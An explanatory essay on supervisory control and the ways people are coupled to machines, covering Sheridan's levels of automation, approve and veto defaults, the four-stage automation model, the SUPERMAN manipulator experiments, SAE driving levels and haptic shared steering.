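# How People and Machines Are Coupled in Supervisory Control, and What This Means for System Design

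## What supervisory control is and how people can be coupled to machines

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, watches the results and adjusts its instructions from time to time, while the computer controls a machine or an industrial process from moment to moment. A pilot who dials an altitude into an autopilot is working this way, and so is the crew of a nuclear power plant for most of a shift. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1960s, when they wanted to operate robot arms on the Moon from Earth. Engineers now apply it to aircraft, ships, chemical plants and factory robots, and more recently to cars and AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal someone gave them.

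In all these settings, a designer must decide how the person connects to the machine. The person might have to approve each action beforehand, might only watch and step in when something looks wrong, or might share control of a steering wheel with the machine. Each of these is a coupling mode, which is the way a person's perception, decisions and actions connect to the machine's at a given time. The choice of mode affects how much the person knows when trouble starts and determines what happens if the person does nothing.

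### From the manual loop to the supervised one

The older arrangement is manual control. For example, an operator might keep the water in a boiler at the right level by hand. The operator reads a gauge, decides that the level is low and opens a valve. The water rises, the gauge changes, and the operator reads it again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action shapes the next one. An action runs open loop when it finishes without feedback to correct it.

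In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) extends this simple picture by putting a computer between the person and the process, which creates two loops. The operator enters a target water level, called a set point, and the computer adjusts the valve whenever the water drifts from it. The low-level loop between computer and valve runs many times a minute, while the high-level loop between operator and computer may run once an hour.

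The standard definitions of supervisory control come from *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop that the US National Research Council held in 1983. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the valves, motors or arms that act on the world). In the broad sense, the computer need only do some complex translating between person and process. For example, it might merge dozens of sensor readings into one display, or turn a short command into a long series of detailed movements without checking their effect as it goes.

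The two senses can look identical to the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, he or she may not know whether its fine behaviour is open loop or closed loop. The difference shows when something disturbs the process. If a pump weakens, a controller in the strict sense opens the valve further to hold the water level, while a computer that only translates commands lets the level fall until the operator notices. The strict sense raises the harder design questions because only then does the machine keep responding to new information while the person's attention is elsewhere.

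Sheridan and Hennessy also divide the computer into two kinds of subsystem. The human-interactive subsystem takes commands from the person, summarises the current state and may give advice. One or more task-interactive subsystems sit below it, and each runs one part of the process. The two kinds of computer are often separated in space or time, because the link is slow or because one upper computer divides its time among many lower ones. Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise in this way.

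The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How much the supervisor has to get involved depends on how capable the staff are. The analogy applies even when the computer is only a few relays. In one of the workshop's examples, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

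### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In a nuclear plant, planning means deciding what to hand to the automatic controllers and under what conditions to shut down. Instructing means entering those decisions into the computer as sequences and set points. Once the plant is running, monitoring means checking that the automatic operation is satisfactory and making small changes to set points while it continues. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control loop, either to switch tasks or to take emergency action by hand. Learning means using this experience in the next plan.

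These functions form three nested feedback loops that run at different speeds.

- The inner loop is monitoring, which closes on itself with little or no delay. An operator sees the boiler level running slightly high, lowers the set point and looks again.
- The middle loop runs from intervening back to instructing. An operator who has switched off a faulty controller and steadied the level by hand must then tell the computer what to do next.
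- The outer loop runs from learning back to planning, and may take weeks. After a bad start-up the crew changes the procedure for the next one.

Sheridan and Hennessy place routine adjustments in the inner loop, minor faults and stoppages in the middle loop, and major faults and shutdowns in the outer loop. A coupling mode that suits one loop can therefore be useless in another. It is sensible to ask a person to approve next month's start-up plan, but asking them to approve every valve movement would add a slow human step to a fast loop.

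Other versions of the list differ a little. In the paper that builds up the diagrams, Sheridan counts six functions, adding a separate step before intervening in which the operator discovers that the automation has failed or finished. In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan calls this extra step diagnosing. The addition is reasonable because an operator can know that something is wrong well before knowing what it is, and intervening on a wrong diagnosis may make matters worse. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, also use the loops to order training. Trainees would first learn to monitor and intervene, then to learn from experience and instruct the computer, and only later to plan, with periods on the job in between.

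The division of work between person and computer varies by plant and by fault. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme abnormality, inserting boron rods and injecting coolant at high pressure. The crew must take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely. The fastest and most drastic responses are therefore automated, while people handle the less clear-cut cases. The workshop's reason for keeping people in that role was that they were then considered far better than any computer at finding a good course of action in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such situations in advance. That judgement was about the computers of 1984, so any designer who relies on it today has to check it again for the machine in question.

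Supervising is also intermittent, whereas manual control is continuous, and it relies more on thinking than on trained hand-eye skills. A supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system and might not be able to evaluate them all even with the data available. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore say that the computer should ideally provide exactly the information needed for a decision, in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to anything that needs attention, and suggest possible actions or at least explain the consequences of each.

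### The problem of delay

The engineers at MIT came to supervisory control through the problem of signal delay in remote manipulators. From about 1945, operators handled radioactive material by moving one manipulator arm while a linked arm inside a sealed cell copied the motion. Electrical links and television later let operators sit much further away, but over a long enough distance the signal takes noticeable time. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) gives a round trip of five to six seconds between the Earth and the Moon by relay satellite. With that delay, an operator who tries to correct the arm continuously is responding to where it was several seconds earlier.

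Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted a delay between the two halves of such a manipulator and watched what people did. Most of them fell into the same strategy without any prompting. They made a move, stopped, waited to see the result and then made the next move. Each move ran open loop, and the wait closed the loop afterwards. The strategy worked, and it made the cost of delay easy to predict from trials without any delay. Roughly,

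time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × length of delay).

With a three-second delay, a job of ten moves, each of which the operator has to check, takes at least 30 seconds longer than the same job done on site, even though the amount of work is the same.

Ferrell had used a rudimentary device that could move in two directions and grasp. Black repeated the test with an arm that had six degrees of freedom, so it could move and turn in every direction. Two video recorders, with one tape threaded through both, delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. All of them moved and waited, though nobody had told them to, and completion time again rose in line with the number of waits. Each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself, so the 30 seconds above is a minimum. Delay did the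 most harm in the final positioning, which requires many small moves to be precise. Black also noticed that people could not hold the control arm still while they waited, and that even their breathing could shift it during a fine alignment.

Moving faster does not help the operator, because the time is spent waiting. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer-controlled remote unit that could make limited decisions while a person supervised from home base. The control loop that needs quick correction then runs entirely at the remote end, between the arm's sensors and motors. If the operator can send "grasp the block" as one instruction and check the result once, they wait once instead of ten times, and the total wait falls from 30 seconds to three.

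An early experiment shows that the saving is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a pair of jaws and a block on a computer screen. The operator could call up three routines that ran at the remote site. The first grasped and lifted the block, the second found the hole it belonged in, and the third lowered and released it. The routines used simulated touch sensors, so they closed their own control loops. At a delay of 12.8 seconds, the two operators needed about a third fewer commands with all three routines than without any. Both found the job much easier and seemed less strained, but they did not reliably finish sooner. One averaged 207 seconds with the routines, compared with 260 in an earlier set of trials without them and 210 in a later set. The other averaged 286 seconds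 with the routines and 230 without.

McCandlish's explanation was that the operators still waited to see that a routine had done what they intended before they called up the next one. Two people are too few to settle much, but the behaviour fits the 1983 workshop's conclusion that an operator who does not trust the lower-level system may spend a lot of extra time checking it, and that this checking depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whether or not the impression is right. Local control removes the need to wait during a movement, but operators may still want to check the result before starting the next one.

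With no delay, McCandlish's operators took about 50% longer with the routines than without them, and the slowness irritated them. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on research needs in space, argues that supervisory control has advantages even without delay, because a local controller can react faster than a distant person when the arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds. These findings are compatible, because the benefit depends on whether the local controller is faster or more reliable than the person it relieves. McCandlish's routines were not designed for speed, since they stopped all motion before proceeding. The benefit therefore has more to do with the controller's quality than with distance, and Sheridan notes in the same chapter that supervisory control does not require the machine to be far away.

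### Ways of coupling a person to a machine

Once a computer can close the loop by itself, it and a person can divide the work in several ways. In a 1978 report on undersea manipulators, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew the distinction that most later writers use. Person and computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel. They *trade* control when they take turns at the same task, as when a driver switches on an automatic system, lets go of the wheel and takes it back at the motorway exit.

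The terms are not always used this way. Hawley and colleagues, summarising Sheridan's later books, describe shared control as a person and a computer controlling *different aspects* of a system at the same time. Ordinary cruise control would then count as sharing, since the car holds the speed while the driver steers. It does not count under the 1978 definition, because the driver has traded control of the speed and kept manual control of the steering. The narrower 1978 definition is more useful because two agents acting on the same wheel can feel or oppose each other's actions in a way that two agents with separate jobs cannot.

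In shared control, the computer also either extends what the person can do or relieves them of some of the effort. In traded control, it either stands by as a backup or replaces the person for a time. Hawley and colleagues give the example of a Patriot air defence operator who trades control to the computer by switching from semi-automatic to automatic operation to engage a ballistic missile. They say the central difficulty in trading is deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back.

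Some couplings concern decisions more than movements. A machine may propose an action and wait for approval, or it may announce the action and carry it out unless the person objects within a set time. These are adjacent levels on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, and they may feel much the same to the operator in calm conditions. The difference matters when the operator is busy, asleep or confused and does not respond, because a machine that needs approval will not act, while one that only allows a veto will.

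| Coupling mode | Who acts, and when | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person, continuously | Nobody corrects the process, and it drifts |
| Shared | Person and machine, on the same task at the same time | The machine's share continues alone, which may or may not be enough |
| Traded | Person or machine, in turns, with a handover between | Whoever has control keeps it; if the machine gives it up, nobody has it unless there is a fallback |
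| Approve or veto | The machine proposes, the person rules on it, the machine carries it out | Approve: the action does not happen. Veto: it happens when the time runs out |
| Monitor and intervene | The machine, continuously; the person when something looks wrong | The machine carries on, mistakes included |
| Answer requests | The machine, until it meets a case it cannot handle and asks | The machine waits or falls back on a safe default |

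Real systems mix these forms of coupling. In the nuclear plant, the crew monitors most controllers, works some valves by hand and trades control with the automation during a start-up. The coupling can also differ between parts of one task, as it does for the driver with cruise control. Hawley and colleagues treat manual and supervisory control as the ends of a continuum, and they want operators of a supervised system to be able to fall back on direct control when necessary.

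A coupling mode differs from an automation mode, which is a setting of the machine, such as an autopilot's descent mode. A pilot may monitor and intervene in the same way throughout a flight while the autopilot passes through half a dozen automation modes.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and policymakers often describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to the loop. A person is *in the loop* when the task cannot go forward properly without their action, as in manual control or approval. A person is *on the loop* when the machine can complete the task alone and the person watches with the power to stop or change it, as in monitoring or a timed veto. A person *out of the loop* neither takes part nor follows events closely enough to step in usefully. Someone who only answers requests is out of the loop until a request arrives, and then has to get into it quickly.

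Phrases such as "in the loop" are handy, but they don't distinguish the authority a person has from what the person actually knows. Someone who approves fifty proposals an hour without reading them is formally in the loop but doesn't know what the proposals say. Researchers use a separate set of terms to describe the person's actual state.

Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means and forecast of what comes next. Hawley and colleagues take this three-part definition from the engineer Mica Endsley. For example, a plant operator has situation awareness if they see the water level falling, realise that a valve has stuck and expect the automatic safeguards to trip within minutes. An operator who has only noticed the falling level has just the first part, perception.

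Workload is how much attention and effort a job takes, compared with what the person has to give. Designers usually look for overload first, but Hawley and colleagues warn that underload, with long stretches in which almost nothing happens, can be more troublesome.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes a person respond slowly or wrongly when the automation requires intervention. Awareness can lapse within minutes, and a good display may restore it. Manual skill fades much more slowly without practice, and an operator who has lost it may understand exactly what is going wrong in the plant and still handle a valve badly.

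## The view that designers should choose what to automate and how far

An operator is often out of the loop because a designer gave the computer, years earlier, the jobs that used to keep the operator informed. Function allocation means making that choice deliberately. The designer breaks the work into functions, such as reading sensors or choosing a valve setting, and decides how much of each the machine will do. Supporters of this approach hold that automation comes in degrees, and that the right degree may differ from one function to another.

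An early version of this view assigned whole jobs to either people or machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. He listed people as better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and reasoning deductively. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan calls the list obviously out of date, because sensors and computers have since overtaken people in several of its categories. Experts have not agreed on a replacement, perhaps because machines keep improving.

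A list like this also assigns each job entirely to the person or entirely to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms when nobody could build a robot that worked reliably on the seabed without an operator. If the only choices had been full automation or none, the designers of these vehicles would have had to leave everything to the operator. Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter this all-or-nothing idea.

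The best argument for choosing what to automate, and how far, is that most real jobs mix predictable and unpredictable parts. Fetching a tool from a rack bolted to the vehicle is the same every time, but finding a nut on a wreck varies. Automating the whole job produces a machine that fails on the wreck, while automating none of it leaves a skilled person fetching tools all day. In *Superman*, a 1979 report on an experimental system, Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's version of the principle: "We automate what we understand and can predict". The human supervisor handles the rest. Designers have to divide the work in any case, because every machine with a computer in it embodies some division, whether or not anybody thought about it.

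### Ten levels for a single decision

Suppose that the pump feeding a boiler is failing, and that somebody or something has to decide whether to switch to the standby pump. Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten ways to divide such a decision between person and computer. Later writers usually condense them like this:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
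3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
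10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Up to level 4, the operator still switches the pumps. The computer affects only the operator's options, although an operator who sees three may never think of a fourth. At level 5, the computer starts the pump once the operator approves. This saves some manual work but removes an informal check, because an operator who has to walk to the panel might notice on the way that the standby pump has been taken apart.

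Levels 5 and 6 are approval and veto, so if the operator does not answer, a level 5 system leaves the failing pump running and a level 6 system changes it over. The better default depends on how often the computer is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, *M* the cost of failing to act when action was needed, and *W* the cost of acting when it was not. When nobody answers, then on average

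cost under approval = *p* × *M*

cost under veto = (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose the computer is right 95% of the time, a missed changeover loses ten hours of production, and a needless one loses one hour. If the operator doesn't respond, the average loss is 9.5 hours when the computer needs approval and three minutes when it acts unless vetoed, so level 6, the veto, is the sensible choice. Now suppose the computer is just as accurate but proposes to shut down the whole plant, and that a needless shutdown loses 100 hours while failing to shut down when necessary loses only two. If the operator doesn't respond, the average loss is 1.9 hours under approval and five under veto, so the designer should require approval.

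The computer's average accuracy may be too high a value for *p*. Operators are most likely to fail to respond when several things are going wrong at once, and the computer may also be least reliable then. A designer should therefore estimate *p* for those moments, which will tend to favour approval more than the average does.

The length of the veto period matters as well. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found details in the original three-page table that the condensed list omits. In the 1978 wording, a level 6 computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed version mentions only a restricted time. A three-second countdown fits the condensed wording, but if the operator needs a minute to check the standby pump, a system with that countdown is effectively at level 7.

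At level 7 the operator can no longer prevent the action, only try to undo it. That may be acceptable for pumps, which an operator can switch back, but it is much riskier for anything irreversible, such as releasing a chemical. At levels 8 and 9 the operator is also no longer guaranteed to be told about the action. At level 8 the operator has to suspect that something has happened before asking about it.

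The original table also listed the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which had to come first. Its title limited the scale to a "single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant full autonomy over one decision, and one plant could have a decision at level 2 and another at level 7. Many later users applied the levels to whole systems, and Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan as surprised that people took the descriptions so seriously. Sheridan also writes in his book that the scale was never meant to tell designers which level to choose.

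### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to make that choice. The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, but a computer can also help by collecting data or working out what they mean. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four types, which correspond roughly to the stages by which a person handles information:

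- **Information acquisition** is sensing and collecting data, as when radar tracks an aircraft.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data imply, for example where the aircraft will be in ten minutes.
- **Decision and action selection** is choosing what to do about it.
- **Action implementation** is carrying out the choice.

Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. For example, a medical infusion pump may automatically deliver a drug all night at a rate a nurse chose, so its implementation is highly automated but its decision-making is not.

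The designer begins by proposing a type and level of automation for each function. The primary tests are how the proposal would affect people's mental workload and situation awareness, and whether they would lose skills or become complacent, checking the automation too little because it usually works. If the proposal does badly on any of these, the designer changes the level and tests again. If it passes, the designer applies secondary tests, which include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its wrong decisions or actions would be. If it fails any of those, the designer starts again.

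The order matters because engineers might otherwise start with what the machine can do and consider the operator last. Parasuraman and colleagues justify this order by arguing that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add new coordination work. But the procedure has no formula for weighing a lighter workload against a loss of skill, so two careful teams could reach different designs.

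### Working through an air traffic conflict

In a hypothetical case, two airliners are at the same altitude on converging tracks, and in eight minutes they will pass closer together than the rules allow. A designer wants to help the controller who has to separate them, and first proposes heavily automating every stage of the task. The computer would track both aircraft, predict the conflict, choose a turn for one of them and transmit the instruction unless the controller vetoed it within 20 seconds.

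Automating information acquisition easily passes the test of human performance. Controllers gain little from plotting positions by hand, and automatic tracking leaves them more time to think about the traffic. The designer might still reject a filter that hides aircraft the computer classifies as irrelevant, because the controller could not notice that the proposed turn would bring a hidden aircraft into conflict.

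Automatic analysis also reduces the workload, since the computer can compare every pair of aircraft many times a minute, but it has trouble with the reliability test. Suppose the detector catches 99% of real conflicts and raises a false alarm for only 1% of safe pairs, and that one pair in 1,000 is really in conflict. Among 100,000 pairs, the detector catches 99 of the 100 real conflicts but also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs, so only about one alert in eleven is genuine. Controllers who learn this may start to dismiss alerts, so the first proposal fails even though the detector is right about 99% of pairs.

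The designer could have the computer wait until the aircraft are closer, when its predictions are better. That would reduce false alarms but leave the controller less time to act. The designer could also show early predictions quietly on the display and sound an alarm only for later, more certain ones. This second design keeps the analysis highly automated but gives the controller a better idea of how much to trust it.

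Automating the decision stage at level 6 does worse when judged by its effects on the controller. A controller with 20 seconds to veto a turn has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing before judging whether the turn is safe. After months in which the computer is nearly always right, the controller may stop checking and may also get out of practice at solving conflicts. The designer therefore drops to level 3, where the computer offers a few solutions, or level 4, where it offers one, and the controller decides. The consequences of errors also favour this change, since a needless turn wastes some fuel but a turn into another aircraft could kill hundreds of people.

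For action implementation, the computer could send the chosen instruction to the cockpit as text when the controller presses a button. This saves the controller from reading it over the radio and removes the risk of a misheard number. It also makes a hasty choice quicker to carry out, so the designer might have the computer display the new flight path first and require the controller to confirm it.

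| Stage | First proposal | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Automatic, with irrelevant aircraft hidden | Automatic, with all aircraft visible |
| Analysis | Automatic, with an alarm for every predicted conflict | Automatic, with uncertain predictions shown quietly |
| Decision | Computer chooses, controller may veto | Computer suggests, controller chooses |
| Action | Automatic transmission | Computer transmits after the controller confirms |

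The result applies only to this function. Telling a pilot which radio frequency to use next is routine and easy to correct, so the same designer might let the computer do it and inform the controller afterwards. According to an undated article on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, actual decision tools for controllers are at levels 2 to 5, well below what autopilots had reached in the cockpit. A later section examines the evidence on whether a lower level at the decision stage leaves people better prepared for failures.

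### SUPERMAN, a test of partial automation

Dividing a job between a person and a machine is only worthwhile if the two together do better than a person doing the whole job. Brooks and Sheridan tested this at MIT with SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled arm with six degrees of freedom. The experiments favoured manual control because they had no signal delay and a clear television picture. Engineers had first turned to supervisory control to cope with signal delay, so here it had to succeed without that advantage.

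The operators used four kinds of manual control. They used switches to set the speed of one movement at a time, and a joystick to set speeds by hand. In the other two kinds, they moved a master arm and the remote arm copied its position. Only one of these two also returned forces to the operator's hand, so that the operator could feel the remote arm touch something.

Under supervisory control, operators started routines that the computer had already learned. To remove a nut, the operator placed the arm's hand over the nut, lined it up and pressed a button. The computer gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. Resistance meant that the nut was still on the thread, so the computer went back and turned it again. The operator dealt with the nut's unpredictable position, and the computer did the repetitive turning.

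Brooks and Sheridan chose six tasks that resembled underwater work. The table shows what the person still had to do in each one, and which kinds of manual control remained faster.

| Task | The person's part under supervisory control | Manual controls that were faster |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Press a button | Copying arm with force feedback |
| Return the tool | Press a button | Copying arm with force feedback |
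| Remove a nut | Line up the hand, then press a button | Copying arm with force feedback |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Go to each block and choose a bucket | Both copying arms |
| Open or close a valve | Line up the hand and choose a direction | None with one camera view; the simpler manual controls with two |
| Dig up simulated soil | Position the shovel for each scoop | Both copying arms |

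In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, a shorter paper on the same work, Brooks and Sheridan conclude that supervisory control was better than every manual method except the copying arm with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to error. The results for individual tasks support a narrower claim about speed. Supervisory control was consistently faster than switches and joysticks, but in sorting and digging even the copying arm without force feedback was faster than supervisory control. In those two tasks, the person had to aim again for every block or scoop, so the computer had less to take over.

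Supervisory control generally reduced errors such as collisions and dropped objects, but by varying amounts. When fetching tools, the copying arms produced only slightly more errors than the computer did. Automation also introduced a new error, because people sorting blocks quickly sometimes pressed the wrong button and the computer then carried the block to the wrong bucket.

The benefit was greatest in the two tool tasks, where the location was known beforehand and the person only had to press a button. Untrained people also gained more than trained ones. Both findings fit the argument for automating the predictable parts and suggest that the value of a given level of automation depends on who uses it. Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason in principle for a computer to be slower than a person with a force-feedback arm, since it could copy the person's best movement. In practice, the computer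 lost time to calculations and followed rigid paths, while people adapted their movements as they went.

The experiment was small, and some of its results were calculated rather than measured. It involved seven people, including Brooks, who had more than 200 hours of practice. Only three people did each of the first four tasks, and only one did the valve and digging tasks. Brooks and Sheridan cut the planned 1,120 trials to 680. In the two tool tasks, the computer took the same time whichever manual control it was compared with, so they did not repeat the supervisory trials for each one. For the nut and valve tasks, they ran no supervisory trials and calculated the times by adding the time a person took to reach the object to the computer's fixed working time. They reported no significance tests, and their comparison left out the time needed to teach the computer its routines, which could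 cancel the advantage of supervisory control for a job done once.

Sheridan and Verplank had predicted that teaching and running a routine would be slower than manual control for simple tasks and faster beyond some level of complexity. The SUPERMAN results neither confirmed nor refuted this. When Brooks and Sheridan tried to rank the tasks by complexity, the order changed with the type of manual control, so there was no single level of complexity at which the routine became faster.

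People doing the manual trials also complained of fatigue and boredom and needed rests between runs, while the supervisory trials ran back to back without complaints. Brooks and Sheridan had not set out to measure fatigue, but it would matter to someone working a whole shift.

When a task is divided between a person and a computer, the person may also have to take over quickly. Operators could interrupt SUPERMAN by pulling on the master arm, but the remote arm had moved by then and the master arm had not. To keep the remote arm from jumping to match the master, the computer preserved the difference between their positions at takeover and removed it gradually. In a simulated emergency, two people took over and steered around an imaginary wall. Both took about two seconds longer on average with a joystick than with the master arm, even though the master arm started out of alignment. A method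 of manual control that seems adequate for routine work may therefore be a poor choice for taking over in an emergency.

### From ten levels to the driving levels

Researchers still build on these schemes. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits the four-stage model with shaping decades of experiments, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) uses it to divide research between scientists and AI. Other papers adapt the levels to AI agents. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, matches its five levels to ranges on the 1978 scale.

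The best-known scale in practice is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in a standard called J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as an example of how a scale of levels can anchor both regulation and industry practice. The levels give the driver these jobs:

| SAE level | What the car does | What the driver must do |
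|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | May warn or intervene briefly | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road continuously and correct the car |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving in defined conditions | Be ready to take over when the car asks |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving in defined conditions and reaches a safe stop if necessary | Nothing while the system is driving |
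| 5, full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

A level describes a feature while it is in use, so the same car can be at level 1 when adaptive cruise control keeps its distance from the car ahead, and at level 2 when it also steers. The driver's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. According to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), partial automation (level 2) requires continuous human supervision, whereas conditional automation (level 3) handles the whole driving task within set scenarios and returns control to the driver when it needs help.

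At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must still watch for hazards such as a stopped lorry and respond to them, even if the car gives no warning. At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over. At level 4, the car must bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds.

The four-stage model shows how unusual the level 2 arrangement is. The car senses the road, interprets it, chooses a path and follows it, so all four stages are automated. But the driver must also sense and interpret the road throughout the drive, in case the car gets either wrong. An SAE level records who has this job but doesn't establish that the person can do it. Under Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure, a designer would test whether people can keep it up before assigning it to them.

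## The view that people and machines should share control continuously

Supporters of continuous shared control would have the driver of an SAE level 2 car keep steering while monitoring it, with driver and car both turning the same wheel. When something goes wrong, the driver is already steering and can correct the car by turning the wheel harder, without first taking over.

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) begin by describing a vicious circle. Pilots who rely on an autopilot lose practice and make mistakes when they fly by hand. Regulators may respond by giving the autopilot more of the work, which reduces the pilots' practice further. To break the circle, Abbink, Mulder and Boer draw four guidelines from earlier research. The person should (1) always remain in control, though authority should be able to shift smoothly, (2) get continuous feedback about what the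 automation is doing and where its limits lie, (3) interact with the automation continuously, and (4) perform better or work less hard than without the automation.

For example, a car's camera might mistake a strip of tar for the edge of the lane, so the car starts to drift towards the verge. A driver who has handed over the steering must see the drift, reach for the wheel and work out how far to turn it, whereas one who shares the steering feels the wheel start to turn and holds it still.

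*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes the purpose of shared control as keeping people in the loop so that they can catch errors when the automation reaches its limits. Better driving is not the main aim. In 2011, Abbink, Mulder and Boer said it was still an unproven hypothesis that people would keep their skills and awareness this way. A later section covers experiments comparing shared with traded control.

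### What counts as shared control

Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) found in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* that researchers in different fields used the term "shared control" differently, and proposed a stricter definition than the one from 1978. Under their definition, a person and a robot share control when they are "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a dynamic task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances.

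Each part of the definition excludes some systems. "Congruently" means at the same time, so a driver and an autopilot that take turns are trading control rather than sharing it. A perception-action cycle includes both sensing and acting, so a lane-departure buzzer, which senses the road but never steers, does not qualify. The condition that either the person or the machine could do the task alone excludes the computers that stabilise some military aircraft because, as de Winter and colleagues point out, such an aircraft cannot fly if its computer fails.

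This last condition is hard to apply to machines that help people with disabilities. Abbink and colleagues count intelligent wheelchairs and robotic prostheses as shared control, although many users could not do the task without them. These devices meet the condition only if "under ideal circumstances" is read very broadly.

The same paper gives three axioms, which are really recommendations for designers and researchers:

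- **Communication.** Person and robot should combine their efforts into one action, decision or plan, and each should directly sense how the other is changing it. The robot should behave much as a person would, to keep conflicts rare. When they do conflict, the person needs the time and ability to influence the robot.
- **Use.** Sharing does most for safety where conditions can quickly go beyond what the designers planned for and the person must adapt fast. It does most for performance where the person's abilities are the main limit and the robot complements them. Designers should make the system's limits explicit.
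- **Testing.** Researchers should test a system both inside and outside the conditions its designers had in mind.

The communication axiom explains the interest in steering wheels and joysticks. A car takes a moment to change course after its wheel turns, so a driver holding the wheel can feel a bad correction by the automation before the car moves sideways, while a driver who only watches the road notices it later.

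The axiom about use is an empirical claim that experiments could refute. The axiom about testing came partly from self-criticism. Abbink and colleagues admit that they and other groups had often tested shared systems only on tasks the systems were designed for, where their weaknesses would not show.

### How haptic shared control works

In haptic shared control, person and machine both apply force to one control device, and the position of that device directly controls the vehicle. Basic versions are already on sale as lane-keeping assistance. A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

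1. Sensors measure the car's position and heading, and the computer predicts how far the car will stray from its planned path. One system that Abbink, Mulder and Boer built looks 0.7 seconds ahead.
2. The computer calculates the steering angle that would bring the car back to the path.
3. It compares this desired angle with the wheel's actual angle.
4. A motor applies a torque, or turning force, to the wheel in proportion to the gap.
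5. The driver feels the torque and can relax and let the wheel turn, tense up to resist it, or actively turn the wheel the same way.
6. The resulting angle of the wheel steers the car.

The motor behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the desired angle:

torque = stiffness × (desired angle − actual angle).

As an illustration, take a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian and a computer that is steering straight ahead. The driver sees a pothole and turns the wheel half a radian, or about 29 degrees, to go round it. The motor pulls back with 2 × 0.5 = 1 newton-metre. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that feels like a half-kilogram weight hanging from the rim. The driver can easily hold the wheel there and then relax to let it return. (The sum leaves out friction and the steering's own tendency to straighten.)

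The stiffness determines how much authority the machine has, as these illustrative values show:

| Stiffness, in newton-metres per radian | Torque needed to hold the wheel 0.5 radian away | What the driver experiences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Manual control |
| 0.2 | 0.1 newton-metres | A faint hint |
| 2 | 1 newton-metre | A clear pull that is easy to resist |
| 20 | 10 newton-metres | A pull that is tiring to resist |
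| 100 | 50 newton-metres, like 25 kilograms on the rim | Near-automatic control |

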